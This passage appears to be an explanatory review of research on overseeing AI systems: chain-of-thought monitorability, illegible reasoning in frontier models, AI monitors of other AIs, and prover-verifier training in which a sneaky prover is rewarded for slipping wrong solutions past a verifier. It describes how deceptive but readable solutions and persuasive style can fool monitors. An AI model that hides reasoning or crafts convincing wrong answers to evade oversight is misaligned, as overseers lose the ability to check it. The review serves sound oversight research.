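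With real language models, asking for probabilities was often no better than asking for a move. The probabilities helped consistently only after the researchers corrected them so that, for example, moves rated at 70% were right about 70% of the time. An overseer who trusts an AI's stated confidence as given could therefore be worse off than one who ignores it. But a developer with records of the AI's past performance could correct the numbers before anyone sees them.

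### How readable frontier models' reasoning is

These experiments mostly used reasoning that a reader can at least parse, but models don't always produce such reasoning. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a 2025 paper by Jose cited by Roytburg and colleagues, used an AI judge to look for meaningless text in models' reasoning.

*人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans find AI harder and harder to understand"; Techno 之王, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports a podcast interview with Bronson Schoen of the safety organisation Apollo Research. Schoen's work includes reading frontier models' private reasoning. This reasoning contained some English words far more often than normal text does, and Schoen estimated that those words had roughly their usual meaning only about a third of the time. Schoen's explanation was that nothing in training pushes the reasoning towards standard English.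 Partner training might provide that push, but only if the partner needs standard English.

Davies and Bearman (2026) reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish about their models' written reasoning in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind also finds its newest model harder to monitor, but says the model's reasoning is still legible.

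Monitoring depends on more than readability. Davies and Bearman point out that the model must also need to write its reasoning down to do the task, and that the text must match what the model computed. If a model can do a task without writing anything, its text may be easy to read but leave out the part that matters. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) therefore measure both legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output.

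In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI examined how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. It expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used tests that AISI ran before models' release to show that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

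Developers already use something like a translator. OpenAI's published account of misbehaviour by its AI agents includes plain-language interpretations beside excerpts from their reasoning. These interpretations help, but readers who can't follow the original reasoning have to trust them, as they would with Kim and Lee's translator.

A stronger reader might also cope better. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), using one frontier AI agent to monitor another is typical. If the monitor is as capable as the model it watches, the reasoning doesn't need to suit a weaker reader. But people then depend on a monitor they may not be able to check, and there is reason for caution because Kirchner's equal-sized verifier never became harder to fool.

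### Easy to follow and still wrong

Even perfectly readable reasoning may not show a reader which steps matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step of a model's reasoning affected its answer and tested whether the text alone revealed which steps mattered. The text revealed this reasonably well when the answer was incorrect, but hardly at all when it was correct. This is somewhat reassuring for a supervisor looking for errors, but less so for one who wants to know why a model did the right thing.

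A deceptive solution can be clearer than an honest one. In the paint problem, a reader can follow every line, and only one figure is false. A junior that took over after that figure would reason correctly from it and still get the wrong answer.

Tandem training does little to prevent well-hidden errors, since a failed attempt earns nothing whether its error is obvious or hidden. It does somewhat favor mistakes that the junior can notice and repair, but a weaker junior will miss many mistakes.

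Clearer writing can also make a reader worse at catching incorrect solutions, which is the most important part of the job. For example, if a reader sees 80 correct solutions and 20 incorrect ones, and a new style makes all of them more convincing, the reader may accept more of the incorrect ones.

| | Old style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 70% | 90% |
| Incorrect solutions accepted | 30% | 60% |
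| All judgments that are right | 70% | 80% |
| Incorrect solutions that get through | 6 | 12 |

The reader's overall accuracy rises by ten percentage points, but the reader also accepts twice as many incorrect solutions. If half of the solutions were incorrect, accuracy would fall from 70% to 65%. Kirchner and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect solutions in their human test, which makes it harder to mistake a merely persuasive style for a checkable one.

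An adversarial prover tests for this problem because it is rewarded when the verifier accepts its wrong solutions. The verifier therefore has to learn to tell correct solutions from convincing wrong ones, which gives the helpful prover a reason to write in a way that wrong solutions can't match. In the paint problem, for instance, the verifier would have to learn to check the division instead of trusting the tidy layout.

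This works only if the verifier learns to find errors and not just to recognise which prover wrote the solution. When Kirchner and colleagues tried a different reward, the helpful and sneaky provers developed such different styles that a tiny model could tell them apart. They suspect the verifier then relied on style. A human overseer could likewise learn that deceptive answers look sloppy, and then miss the neat ones.

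The verifier also learns only from the deceptions that the sneaky prover finds, and the researchers needed the correct answers to label those as wrong. They expect the method to be less useful where correct answers are too hard or expensive to obtain, which is often where people most need help checking.
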